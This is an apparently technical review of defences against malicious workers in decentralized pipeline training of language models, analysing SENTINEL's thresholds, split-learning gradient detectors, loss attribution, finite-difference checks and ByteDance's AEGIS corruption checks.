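SENTINEL combines the mean absolute difference, z-scored distance, sign flip ratio and sliced Wasserstein distance, and flags a worker if any of them is outside its limits. To measure each test's contribution, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained their 600-million-parameter model using each test alone. Three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks on activations and activation gradients. The validation loss was 3.82 without any attack, and guessing uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256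 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8.

| Tests in use | Precision | Recall | F1 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip ratio | 42.9% | 83.3% | 56.6% | 8.88 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 40.0% | 94.4% | 56.2% | 6.33 |
| Z-scored distance | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 10.27 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 3.88 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.83 |

The mean absolute difference test provides most of the protection. Used alone, it keeps the loss within about 0.06 of the unattacked run. Adding the other three tests improves on that by only 0.05, but it also flags fewer honest workers, which matters if those workers are volunteers.

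F1 is a poor predictor of how much damage attackers do to the model. The z-scored distance has the second-best F1 but the worst loss, probably because F1 counts every attacker equally, while a single missed attacker can ruin the model. The paper doesn't report which attacks were missed, but constant tensors are a plausible candidate, given how they behave under z-scoring.

The combined run appears to have produced fewer false alarms than the sliced Wasserstein test alone. The percentages for the single-test runs are consistent with 36 attackers, which would mean that the sliced Wasserstein test caught 34 of them and flagged 51 honest workers. Those for the combined run are consistent with 39 attackers, with 36 caught and 7 honest workers flagged. Any single test is enough to flag a worker, so if the signals had been the same, all four tests together could not have produced fewer false alarms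 than one.

Each row of the table is a separate training run, so the tests were not applied to the same signals. Attackers that a test misses keep corrupting the model and the reference, and honest workers then start to look abnormal. The table therefore shows how well each test protects a whole run, not how well it separates honest from false signals in the same traffic. No run used just two or three of the four tests, so it's unclear whether all four are needed.

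### Could a learned detector do better?

A learned detector could use combinations of scores. Suppose honest signals with a high mean absolute difference nearly always have a high sign flip ratio too. A signal with a high difference and hardly any flips would then be suspicious, even if both scores were within their limits. SENTINEL's rule can't catch this because it checks each score separately.

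*Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) computes a Mahalanobis distance at each layer of a language model and learns how to weight the layers with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples. A verifier could combine its deviation scores in the same way. Because the method needs only normal examples, the verifier could train the detector during SENTINEL's warm-up, when all workers are honest. The verifier would still have to retrain the detector as the model changed, and an attacker who obtained a copy of the detector could search for false signals that pass it.

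No published work seems to test a learned detector on traffic between pipeline stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest replacing their four tests with neural networks but leave this to future work. The closest research concerns systems in which participants send intermediate vectors to a central server. *VFLIP* (2024) identifies malicious vectors, then removes and reconstructs parts of the input to the server's model. *SecureSplit* (2026) transforms the vectors to make malicious ones stand out, then filters them by comparison with the majority. In VFLIP's setting, the server receives vectors from several participants for the same example and can check whether they are consistent with each other. But a pipeline verifier normally receives only one worker's output for each batch at a given stage.

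Public training runs would be a good source of realistic data, but the checks their developers describe are mostly on software. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) says that the Node0-7.5B run used a weak form of verification that checked the integrity of participants' code, and that checks on the stages themselves should come later. For Pluralis-8B, *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that verifies each participant's software package before admitting the participant.

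Honest workers in these runs also differed from one another more than workers in a simulated grid do. Snewin reports that workers could join Node0 with weights up to five rounds out of date, and that failed averaging often left replicas of the same stage with different weights. A detector trained only on simulations with identical replicas could flag these honest workers as attackers.

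## How can a stage test the gradients sent back to it?

Activation gradients control a stage's weights directly. Stage 2 computes its parameter gradient as

∇L = K₂ᵀ g₂

where K₂ is the matrix of derivatives of h₂ with respect to the stage's weights. If stage 3 sends −g₂, the parameter gradient reverses exactly, and an honest stage 2 updates its weights in the direction that makes the model worse. Averaging over replicas softens the blow. If three of eight replicas receive reversed gradients, the honest part of the average shrinks to about a quarter of its normal size.

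Stage 2 cannot compute the correct g₂ because it lacks the later weights, but it has h₂, the point at which the gradient should have been evaluated. It can therefore run some tests that have no counterpart on the forward pass.

### Comparison with other gradients

A verifier can apply the same distance tests to gradients as to activations. SENTINEL does this with a separate moving average, which gives the newest step's average a weight of 20%, instead of the 10% used for activations. But gradients probably don't have much of a stable average to compare against. An entry of g₂ is positive if raising that coordinate would increase the loss on the current text, and the sign can easily change with the next text.

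Suppose an entry varies around zero with standard deviation σ. A moving average with this setting is about as precise as a plain average over nine steps, which with eight replicas means 72 signals. The entry's reference would typically have a magnitude of about σ/√72, or 12% of σ, and nearly all of it would be noise.

Comparing a signal with a reference so close to zero mostly measures the signal's size. This can catch a worker that sends ones where honest entries are around 0.00001, but it does little to detect a reversed gradient, because that is as far from zero as the honest one. For both gradients, the sign flip ratio is near 50% and the z-scored distance is near 2. In the main SENTINEL experiments, the checks flagged none of the workers that reversed their gradients.

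Comparing replicas with each other at the same step avoids a stale reference, but the replicas still process different texts. The comparison works better on parameter gradients, which all estimate the same quantity. Suppose the random part of each replica's parameter gradient is ten times as long as the part they share. Two unaltered gradients then have a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions) of about 0.01, and an unaltered and a reversed one have about −0.01. With 12 million weights in a stage, chance would produce only about 0.0003 if the noise were spread evenly over the weights. Real noise is less even, so the margin would be smaller. As with false activations, the outlier would be the stage that received the false gradient, not the one that sent it.

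### Rules that honest gradients obey

A stage can also check for a property that every honest gradient has, whatever the text, and designers can build such a property into training. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a scheme for verifying private training on untrusted GPUs, an honest worker shortens each example's gradient to a norm of at most C before averaging. The average then can't be longer than C, so a trusted processor rejects any average whose norm exceeds C by more than 0.01%. The check needs one pass over the gradient and runs at every step. A pipeline could similarly cap the norm of each token's activation gradient. This would limit the damage from a single message, but the sender could still choose the gradient's direction.

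The running total in a transformer suggests a rule about direction. If B₃ is the matrix of derivatives of stage 3's combined update with respect to h₂, then

g₂ = g₃ + B₃ᵀ g₃

If the second term is not too large, g₂ points roughly the same way as g₃. A verifier that handles both could compare them for the same batch, which should reveal a worker that reversed its gradient. Stage 2 couldn't run this test alone because it never receives g₃. SENTINEL compares each gradient only with its reference. The test would depend on how closely gradients from honest neighbouring stages align in practice, and a free-rider could pass it by forwarding g₃ unchanged.

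### Detectors from split learning

The most developed tests of this kind come from split learning, a two-stage pipeline with an untrusted second stage. A client with private data holds the first layers of a network, and a server holds the rest. The client sends its activations, often with the correct labels, and the server returns gradients.

The main threat is the feature-space hijacking attack. The server uses public data similar to the client's to train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns images into codes and a decoder that turns the codes back into images. It also trains a discriminator to distinguish the client's activations from the encoder's codes. It then sends back gradients that make the client's activations harder to distinguish from the codes. Once the activations match the codes, the decoder can reconstruct the client's private images. The first two detectors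 exploit the fact that these gradients don't depend on the labels.

In Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *SplitGuard*, the client occasionally sends a batch with random labels. An honest server should respond with gradients that are longer and point elsewhere, because the correct answer for the real labels is now wrong. A hijacking server's gradients should look the same as usual. The client collects the gradients from fake batches in a set F, splits the regular ones at random into R₁ and R₂ (together R), and computes

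S = [θ(F, R) d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

Here θ is the angle between the summed gradients of two sets and d is the difference between their average norms. The client rescales S to lie between 0 and 1, and a low score suggests an attack. The client discards its own updates from fake batches, but an honest server can't tell which batches are fake and trains on them too. With 10% fake batches, Erdoğan and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy, and an epoch (one pass through the training data) took about 22% longer.

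Fu, Ma and colleagues showed how a server can evade SplitGuard in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (2023). Their attack, SplitSpy, trains a separate honest model and uses it to predict the labels. Samples with the largest prediction errors are probably fake, so the server returns honest gradients for those and hijacking gradients for the rest. SplitGuard's scores then fell within the range of honest training. However, *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024) describes SplitSpy as weaker than the original attack when the client isn't using SplitGuard.

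Fu and colleagues concluded that the client should examine gradients without altering the training data. Their detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, computes the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients in a batch (2,016 pairs for 64 images). In honest training, gradients are more similar for images with the same label than for images with different labels. The detector combines the gap between the average similarities of same-label and different-label pairs, the overlap between their ranges, and how smoothly the averages change over time. The underlying pattern is strong enough that *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) recovered hidden labels with close to 100% accuracy by clustering gradients.

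Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that the gap is zero under hijacking, because the formula for the gradient does not include the label. The gap should be small, but it need not be zero, because the formula still includes the image. Images of cats and trucks can produce different average gradients even if the server ignores their labels.

The detector starts at step 50 and decides over a window of ten steps. It flagged the original attack at step 59, the earliest possible point, on all four image datasets. Scores from batches of 16 images were noisier than those from batches of 64 but still good enough to detect the attack.

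Fu and colleagues then tried four attacks designed against their own detector:

- mixing the hijacking gradients with honest ones, with a weight of 80% on the honest part
- making the discriminator depend on the labels
- alternating ten honest steps with ten hijacking steps
- feeding the labels into the server's autoencoder

The detector caught all four before the server could reconstruct anything meaningful. On two datasets, the mixed gradients resembled honest ones at first, but the honest part shrank as the classifier learned, and the hijacking part became dominant.

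*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) does not use labels. Before training starts, the client trains a local copy of the whole network on 1% of its data, which takes only seven to nine batches on the main datasets, and stores the resulting gradients. It then uses a standard method, the local outlier factor, to measure whether each new gradient lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours do. The client raises an alarm if most of the last ten gradients are outliers. This works because hijacking gradients are more scattered than honest ones, which cluster tightly.

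The detection rates for SplitGuard and SplitOut each come from 100 training runs per dataset. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and the CIFAR sets contain photographs in 10 or 100 classes. The false-alarm columns show the share of honest runs that the client would have stopped.

| Detector | Hijacking runs detected | Share of first epoch before detection | False alarms, MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
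|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast rule | 100% | 2–12% | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% |
| SplitGuard, voting rule | 100% | 55–70% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| SplitOut | 100% | about 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |

SplitOut also caught every SplitSpy run when it used only batches with real labels. It caught every run of an attack that plants a backdoor in the client's layers, and 98% to 100% of runs in which the server averaged the honest and hijacking losses. With more honest training data, its false alarms on the CIFAR sets fell to zero.

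All three detectors were tested on attacks that start at the beginning of training. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that SplitOut may not work if the server behaves honestly at first and attacks later, because even honest gradients from later epochs can look like outliers compared with those from the first epoch. In a training run that lasts months, an attacker would have plenty of time to wait before attacking.

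Other researchers responded with attacks that don't alter the gradients. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) reconstructs images almost as well as hijacking does, and *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) achieves nearly perfect reconstruction when the client holds few layers. These attacks threaten a client's privacy but not a pipeline stage's weights.

### From class labels to next tokens

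*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists these detectors among the defences for language models, but their developers tested them on image classification. The detectors should be easiest to adapt to fine-tuning a language model as a classifier with a few labels, such as spam or not spam.

In next-token prediction, the label is the next token, so there are far more possible labels than in these image datasets. A large batch would still contain many pairs that share a common next token such as "the", so a shortage of pairs is not the main obstacle. But the label is less informative about the gradient, because a token's activation also affects predictions at later positions through attention. Its gradient therefore depends on many next tokens, especially at early stages. A middle stage also lacks the text, so it doesn't have the labels.

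The more serious problem is that these tests were designed to catch a hijacking server, which replaces the training task with another one, whereas a saboteur in a pipeline can simply distort the correct gradient. Reversing every gradient leaves the cosine similarity of each pair unchanged, so the Gradients Scrutinizer would give the same score. SplitGuard's angles and norms don't change either. SplitOut could detect the reversal only if honest gradients had a clear common direction, which a moving reference also needs.

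### Attribution by loss

Instead of inspecting the signals, a coordinator can compare the losses of batches that took different routes. Quinque and colleagues propose this in the IOTA report under the name CLASP, for Contribution Loss Assessment via Sampling of Pathways. The coordinator sends each batch through a random worker at every stage and records the route and the final loss. A worker's score is the average loss over all batches that passed through it:

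ℓ̄ᵢ = (1/|Sᵢ|) Σ ℓₖ, summed over the batches k in Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the set of batches that worker i processed. The coordinator then looks for workers with unusually high averages. The idea comes from Shapley values, a method in game theory for dividing credit among players, but the estimate itself is a simple average.

The published results come from a toy simulation with five stages of five workers. Honest batches had an average loss of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a malicious worker on a batch's route raised both by 10%. Malicious workers received clearly higher scores than honest ones. Honest workers at the same stage as an attacker received lower scores than other honest workers, because a batch that goes through them can't also go through that attacker.

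With one attacker in this set-up, the expected averages are 4.95 for the attacker, 4.50 for the other four workers at its stage and 4.59 for workers at other stages. Ten batches per worker would usually be enough to see the difference. But if the attacker raised the loss by only 0.1%, the difference would be 0.0045. To make that three times the random error, the coordinator would need about 18,000 batches per worker, and the model would change considerably in the meantime.

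CLASP is also poorly suited to detecting gradient attacks because it relies on loss. A batch's loss depends on the activations, so a worker that sends correct activations and false gradients doesn't raise the loss of the batches it handles. Its gradients damage the weights of earlier stages. When the replicas at those stages average their updates, the damage spreads to all of them, so no route has a higher loss than the others. In IOTA, workers make several local updates before averaging. During that time, the worker that received the false gradients may have worse weights than its peers, so CLASP could flag that worker instead of the attacker.

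Quinque and colleagues assume that the reported losses are accurate and that workers at different stages don't cooperate. To check the losses, they suggest that last-stage workers submit their highest-scoring predictions in compressed form, so that validators can recompute them. They left CLASP out of IOTA's initial release. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* describes a later IOTA run on a much larger system than the simulated one, with 100 billion parameters and 16 stages.

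A checker can test a gradient by trying it out and comparing the loss before and after. *Zeno* (2018), a method for data-parallel training, ranks participants' gradients by how much a small step along each would reduce the loss on a sample of data. Stage 2 could do something similar by making a trial update, running a batch through the pipeline again and undoing the update if the loss rises. This should expose a reversed gradient. But the trial update mixes the effect of the gradient with that of the stage's own weights, and there is a more direct way to test the gradient.

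### Nudging the activation

The activation gradient is a prediction of how the loss will change if the activation changes slightly. Stage 2 can test that prediction by choosing a direction u and a small number ε, sending both h₂ + εu and h₂ − εu through the later stages, and comparing the losses:

[L(h₂ + εu) − L(h₂ − εu)] / 2ε ≈ g₂ · u

Engineers use this finite-difference test to find mistakes in their own gradient code. Suppose an activation has two numbers, g₂ is (0.5, −0.2), and u is (0.6, 0.8). The product g₂ · u is 0.14, so with ε = 0.01 the two losses should differ by 0.0028. If the sender reversed the gradient, the predicted difference would be −0.0028, and if the sender doubled it, 0.0056. The test therefore detects the reversals that a moving reference misses.

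The accuracy of a finite-difference check depends on the size of ε. *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026), a tutorial on optimization, explains that the approximation error grows with ε², while the rounding error grows as ε shrinks because the two losses become nearly equal. It recommends trying several values. *GradRepair-ODE* (2026), which checks gradients for networks defined by differential equations, treats finite differences as evidence about one direction rather than as the true gradient. A mismatch counts against the gradient only if it is larger than the expected numerical error.

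Large activations make this harder. For an activation of 4.2 million numbers, the earlier estimate of a typical gradient entry was 0.000008. If the stage randomly adds 0.01 to or subtracts it from each number in the activation, most of the effects cancel and the two losses differ by only about 0.0003. Near a loss of 3.8, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.016 apart, so the last stage would have to report the loss in higher precision. Rounding inside the later stages could still hide the difference.

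Nudging along the received gradient itself produces a much larger effect. A nudge only a hundredth as long as the random one should make the two losses differ by about 0.006. But a sender can pass this version of the test by deleting part of the gradient. If it sets the gradient to zero for half the tokens and leaves the rest correct, a nudge along what remains changes only the activations for the correct half, so the loss changes exactly as predicted. Random directions would reveal the missing half if the stage could measure the loss precisely enough.

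Testing each direction takes two extra forward passes through every later stage. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so in a pipeline with 16 equal stages, testing one direction after stage 2 adds about 58% to the computation for that batch. Testing every twentieth batch would add about 3% on average. Using h₂ as one of the two points saves a forward pass but makes the approximation less accurate.

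The later workers might also recognize the test, since they receive almost the same activation twice within a short time. A dishonest worker at stage 3 would know which false gradient it had sent and could work out what loss stage 2 expected. It could then use g₃ to adjust its output to produce roughly that loss. Random routing helps because a different replica of stage 3 can run the nudged activations without knowing what the first replica sent.

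A verifier that has g₃ can test stage 3 alone. It sends the two nudged activations to another replica of stage 3 and checks whether

g₃ · [f₃(h₂ + εu) − f₃(h₂ − εu)] / 2ε ≈ g₂ · u

where f₃ is the function that stage 3 computes. This identifies the stage responsible and doesn't involve the others. But two forward passes take about two thirds as much computation as repeating the stage's forward and backward work, which would check every entry of the gradient instead of one direction. The saving may not be worth it.

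Even an exact finite-difference test only checks that the gradient matches the function the later stages computed. Suppose a worker at stage 3 replaces f₃ with another function, uses it for every batch and returns its true derivatives. The nudged activations pass through the same wrong function, so the loss changes as the gradient predicts in every direction. The test also passes if the last stage replaces the target text with another and scores the model's predictions against that. In both cases, stage 2 trains on a correct gradient of the wrong objective. Sending the nudged activations to another replica can expose a single worker that substitutes its own function, but not if all replicas of the stage share the same corrupted weights.

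## How are thresholds set, and which worker gets the blame?

A deviation score measures only how far a signal lies from the reference. To act on it, a verifier needs a threshold, a rule for when to ban a worker, and a way to tell whether the worker that sent a strange signal also caused it. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe all of this for SENTINEL in enough detail to check the arithmetic. A minimum distance that they mark as optional probably matters much more than the target false-alarm rate, which looks like the main setting.

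### SENTINEL step by step

A run begins with a warm-up of 1,000 steps in which only honest workers take part. At each step, the verifier averages the activations from a stage's replicas and updates its reference m:

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 h̄ₜ

Here h̄ₜ is the average over the replicas at step t. For gradients, the two weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The verifier compares each new signal with the reference from the previous step, so a signal can't influence its own score. It keeps the scores from the last 100 steps separately for each test and type of signal.

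Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the stored scores lie. After the warm-up, the verifier flags a score Γ if

|Γ − q₂| ≥ k (q₃ − q₁)

The difference q₃ − q₁ is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores. The multiplier k sets how far the limits, together called the fence, lie from the median q₂. The formula is a variant of Tukey's fences, a common outlier rule, but measures from the median instead of the nearest quartile. With k = 1.5 and normally distributed scores, Tukey's rule would flag about 0.7% of scores and SENTINEL's about 4.3%.

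The verifier therefore keeps adjusting k based on the share of stored scores outside the fence. If the share is above a target false-alarm rate, the verifier multiplies k by 1.1, up to ten times per update. If the share is far below the target, it multiplies k by 0.9 instead. For gradients, the factors are 1.01 and 0.99, so the fence moves more slowly. Finally, the verifier widens the fence if either limit is closer to the median than a fixed percentage of the median.

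Each flagged signal adds one violation to the worker's count, and the verifier leaves the signal out of both the reference and the stored scores. It bans the worker after five violations, or immediately if a score is about 100 times the threshold. After 100 clean steps in a row, the count falls by one.

The settings differ considerably between experiments. In each cell below, the first value is for activations and the second for gradients.

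| Setting | 128 workers, 0.6B model | 256 workers, 0.6B model | 64 workers, 1.2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the old reference | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.99 / 0.85 |
| Starting multiplier k | 1.5 / 3 | 1.5 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Target false-alarm rate | 0.01% / 0.1% | 1% / 1% | 0.1% / 5% |
| Minimum distance from median | 15% / 5% | 25% / 5% | 20% / 5% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues chose these values through preliminary experiments on each configuration. The operator of a public run might also need trial runs, which would be expensive for a large model.

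The warm-up is necessary because signals change quickly early in training. When the researchers turned the checks on earlier, SENTINEL still caught most attackers but also banned many honest workers, and precision stabilized only after roughly 1,000 steps. They argue that an honest warm-up is realistic because the model's owner can start training alone. In their example, the owner of a 40-layer model runs one replica on 40 machines, then admits volunteers to run seven more, which leaves the owner controlling 40 of 320 machines. But a single replica provides 100 scores per window instead of 800, and its machines may all be alike. The fence would then start out fitted to less variation than honest volunteers bring.

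The moving average also matters. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared activations with only the latest average, precision fell to 23% against an attack that sends activations from 100 steps earlier, which is consistent with banning 80 honest workers along with 24 attackers. One reason is that the latest average is easier to corrupt. If the verifier accepts one false signal from eight replicas, the latest average moves by 1/8 of that signal's deviation, but SENTINEL's reference moves by only 1/80. The exact weight matters less. Precision was 95% with a weight of 0.6 on the old reference and 90% with a weight of 0.99, compared with 100% for the standard setting.

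### How often would the checks flag an honest worker?

A worker sends an activation and a gradient at each step, and the verifier runs four tests on each. Suppose each of these eight tests flags 1% of honest signals and the tests are independent. The chance that at least one test flags an honest worker at a given step is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

An honest worker would then accumulate five violations in about 65 steps on average. Forgiveness would hardly help, because the worker would have only a 0.03% chance of getting through the next 100 steps without a flag.

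The 128-worker run used much lower targets, 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for gradients, which give

1 − 0.9999⁴ × 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.44%

Without forgiveness, an honest worker would accumulate five violations in about 1,140 steps. With it, the average time to a ban rises to about 10,000 steps, because a worker has a 64% chance of getting through the next 100 steps without a violation. The checks ran for 4,000 steps after the warm-up, which would still be enough to ban about 30% of honest workers, or 30 to 40 workers in a run without attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues report a precision of 100% for their unattacked run, so the verifiers evidently banned nobody, and the true false-alarm rate must have been well below the target.

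This is surprising, because there are too few stored scores to measure such low rates. With eight workers and 100 steps, the verifier has 800 scores for each test. A single score outside the fence is 0.125% of them, which is above both targets. The verifier therefore widens the fence until it contains every stored score, so the most extreme recent honest score in effect sets the fence. If the verifier then narrowed the fence, it would stop at about the same place.

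A fence in that position would produce too many false alarms. If honest scores keep the same distribution, the chance that a new one is more extreme than the last 800 is 1 in 801, whatever the target. Over eight independent tests, this comes to about 1% per step. Even with forgiveness, an honest worker would last about 900 steps on average, and nearly all honest workers would be gone by the end of the run.

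The verifier also underestimates its own false-alarm rate, because it stores only the scores it did not flag. When an honest score falls outside the fence, the verifier discards it, so the false-alarm rate estimated from the stored scores is close to zero. The verifier then tends to narrow the fence further, and without a lower limit, the fence could keep shrinking.

### Why the minimum distance probably matters most

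The minimum distance provides such a limit. Suppose the median score is 0.50 and the quartiles are 0.49 and 0.51. With k = 1.5, the fence would run from 0.47 to 0.53. A minimum distance of 15% would widen it to run from 0.425 to 0.575, and k would have no effect until it rose above 3.75. If the scores are normally distributed, the wider fence would flag about one honest score in 2.4 million.

Scores could plausibly be this stable, since each one summarizes millions of numbers. The run with 256 workers supports this explanation. Each stage had 16 workers, so the window held 1,600 scores, enough for the verifier to measure its 1% target (16 scores). If the true rate had been 1% per test, the verifier would have banned nearly every honest worker within a few hundred steps, and precision would have fallen to 37.5%, the share of malicious workers at the attacked stages. Instead, precision was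 100% in six of the eight attack experiments, and 98.7% and 85.7% in the other two.

Correlation between the tests can explain only part of this. An unusual batch may well set off several tests at once, so the eight tests flag fewer steps than they would if they were independent. But even if all eight always agreed, they would flag an honest worker on 1% of steps, and the worker would last at most about 900 steps on average. The minimum distance, 25% for activations in this run, is a more likely reason for the high precision. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report a run without it, so this is an inference.

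If this is right, lowering the target false-alarm rate may change very little. The minimum distance protects honest workers, but in the 128-worker run it would also have let an attacker shift an activation score by nearly 15% of the median without risking a flag. The attacker's scores also enter the window like any others, so they can keep the fence from narrowing.

Forgiving past violations also lets attackers send occasional false signals without being banned. A worker that sends one detectable false signal every 101 steps never has more than one violation on its record, provided that no score is extreme enough for an immediate ban. A stricter policy would treat honest mistakes more harshly. Snewin reports that the Node0-7.5B run evicted workers after two failed attempts in a row to average their gradients with other replicas, and that the team plans to refine this policy. A poor internet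 connection alone could cause both failures.

A ban also works only if the banned participant can't easily return. In the SWARM version of SENTINEL, trainers store violations under each worker's unique identifier, so an attacker who can obtain a new identifier starts again with no recorded violations. Avraham and colleagues expect long runs to attract participants who join to disrupt them, and those participants would have a good reason to seek new identifiers after a ban.

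### Which stage caused the alarm?

Suppose a worker at stage 4 of 16 sends a false activation. The 12 later stages compute on it, so their activations for that batch may look wrong too. In a fixed grid, the same 12 honest workers receive this attacker's output at every step. If the verifiers treated each signal separately, all 12 could reach five violations at about the same time as the attacker. On the backward pass, the false activation also affects the gradients that reach stages 1 to 3. One attacker could therefore cause false accusations against the other 15 workers, reducing precision to 1 in 16, or about 6%.

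SENTINEL keeps a tainted list so that workers aren't blamed for errors passed to them from another stage. When a verifier flags a worker, it tells the other verifiers which batch is affected. They leave that batch out of their references and attribute any further anomalies in it to the original alarm. This clears workers in later stages when the false value is an activation, and those in earlier stages when it is a gradient.

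The tainted list works well if the first worker flagged is the guilty one. But Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that an error can start below the threshold and grow as it passes through later layers. If the attacker at stage 4 stays within its threshold and the error first becomes visible at stage 7, the verifier blames the honest worker at stage 7. The list protects stages 8 to 16, but not the worker at stage 7. In a fixed grid, that worker receives the same attacker's output again at the next step, and five such steps are enough to get it banned.

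The verifiers also need to stop the tainted batch from affecting the weights. They still pass the false activation forward, which keeps the pipeline running and avoids alerting the attacker. On the backward pass, they replace the real gradients with the stored moving average, which is small, mostly noise, and therefore only weakly related to the current text.

In the SWARM version, Dolatabadi and colleagues sent zeros instead and found training more stable. This makes sense because zeros add nothing to the affected replica's parameter gradient. If one replica in eight receives zeros, the average over replicas shrinks to about seven eighths of its normal size but keeps roughly the same direction. However, an attacker who receives an all-zero gradient can easily guess that a verifier has flagged the batch.

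Neither replacement protects the last stage, because that stage calculates its own gradient from the loss instead of receiving one from a verifier. The coordinator would have to tell the last stage to discard the batch.

### How random routing spreads the damage

An undetected attacker affects one row of workers in a fixed grid, but can affect all of them when routes change, as they do in SWARM. In the cloud experiment, each weight update used 512 sequences in batches of four, so each of the eight workers at a stage processed about 16 of the 128 batches. If routing is uniformly random, the chance that a particular worker at the next stage receives none of the attacker's 16 outputs is (7/8)¹⁶, or about 12%. The attacker would reach about 88% of the next stage's workers in one update, on average.

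An attacker can also corrupt the references. Each of the 32 trainers kept its own references and handled about four batches per update, so the chance that a particular trainer never used the attacker over ten updates is (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 0.5%. If the trainers don't notice the false signals, nearly all of them add some to their references. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the trainers could then accuse every honest worker at a stage, whereas the worst case in a fixed grid is accusing every worker in one row.

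Honest workers also face more tests per update when they process more batches. With the 128-worker run's target false-alarm rates and 16 batches per update, an honest worker would collect five false alarms in about 71 updates. The trainers record violations in a shared directory, so alarms from all 32 trainers count towards the same limit. But precision was 100% in both SWARM experiments, which is further evidence that the true false-alarm rate was far below the targets.

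### When most of a stage looks wrong

Honest signals can change suddenly too. Snewin reports that the team developing the Node0 software tried limiting gradients according to a moving average. After a sudden jump in the gradients, the average took a long time to readjust and training suffered, so the team switched to fixed limits for each stage. If a real change took honest signals outside SENTINEL's fence, its reference couldn't follow them, because the verifier excludes flagged signals.

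SENTINEL therefore makes an exception when a verifier flags more than half of the remaining workers at a stage in the same step. The verifier treats the change as a result of training itself, clears the alarms, and lets the signals into the reference. A trainer in SWARM can't apply this rule alone, because it observes only one worker per stage at a time.

The rule relies on an honest majority at every stage, and attackers can exploit it if that assumption fails. With three attackers among eight workers, flagging all three isn't enough to trigger the exception. But if false alarms have removed three honest workers, the attackers are three of the remaining five. They can then send obviously false signals together, and the verifier will treat them as a normal change. Attackers at an earlier stage may not need a majority. If their errors spread through random routing and make most workers in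 the next stage look wrong, that stage's verifier will ignore the alarms.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee an honest majority in a network of this size. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that with p stages of d workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of malicious workers b satisfies

b ≤ dp/2 − p √((d/2) ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages of eight workers and ε = 5%, the right-hand side is about −13, so the result guarantees nothing. With 16 workers per stage, it allows 19 malicious workers out of 256, or about 7%. But in the experiment on that grid, 37.5% of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious.

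The formula gives a cautious bound, but the risk is still substantial when calculated directly. If each worker independently has a 25% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of 16 stages has five or more malicious workers out of eight is about 36%. The main experiments avoid this risk by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

The published pseudocode also handles the exception differently from the written description. It increases each worker's violation count before checking whether more than half are suspicious, and clearing the alarms doesn't restore the counts. A real change that lasts five steps could therefore get every worker at a stage banned. Restoring the counts would make honest workers safer, but it would also let attackers with a majority continue indefinitely.

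One result suggests that such mass accusations happen. In the run with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL flagged every worker that sent old activations, but its precision was only 37.5%. It would have the same precision if it flagged all 40 workers at the five attacked stages, 15 of whom were malicious. The same settings produced no false alarms against two other activation attacks, so the thresholds alone can't explain the low precision. Corrupted references are a plausible cause, because an old activation resembles a current one and may pass the tests for a while.

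### Confirming a suspicion by replay

AEGIS, a system ByteDance uses when training language models on its own GPUs, avoids much of this guesswork by repeating suspicious computations (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). It looks for silent data corruption, in which a faulty GPU returns a wrong number without reporting an error. It assumes that faults are accidental and that nobody is trying to hide them.

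AEGIS starts with cheap checks that run during training. One of them uses the fact that there are two ways to calculate the row sums of a matrix product:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here 1 is a column of ones. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which sum to 41 and 93. Summing each row of B first gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the column of these two numbers also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU had returned 20 instead of 19, the first row of the product would sum to 42, which doesn't match the 41 from the second method.

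Rounding causes small mismatches even on a healthy GPU. Lei and colleagues found that errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger to be detected when the check used results already rounded to bfloat16. AEGIS therefore adds up the numbers at 32-bit precision before the GPU rounds them.

Another check compares two computations of the same activations. To save memory, training software often discards activations after the forward pass and recomputes them for the backward pass. AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each result. If the two fingerprints differ at all, one of the computations was wrong.

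For the row-sum check, AEGIS uses a simpler threshold than SENTINEL's. For example, the threshold doubles when a mismatch exceeds it and halves after a period without suspicious results. The threshold can be fairly crude because AEGIS doesn't blame the GPU for exceeding it alone. AEGIS saves the row with the largest mismatch and recomputes it later, usually while the GPU is waiting for data from another pipeline stage. It reports an error only if the new result differs from the original.

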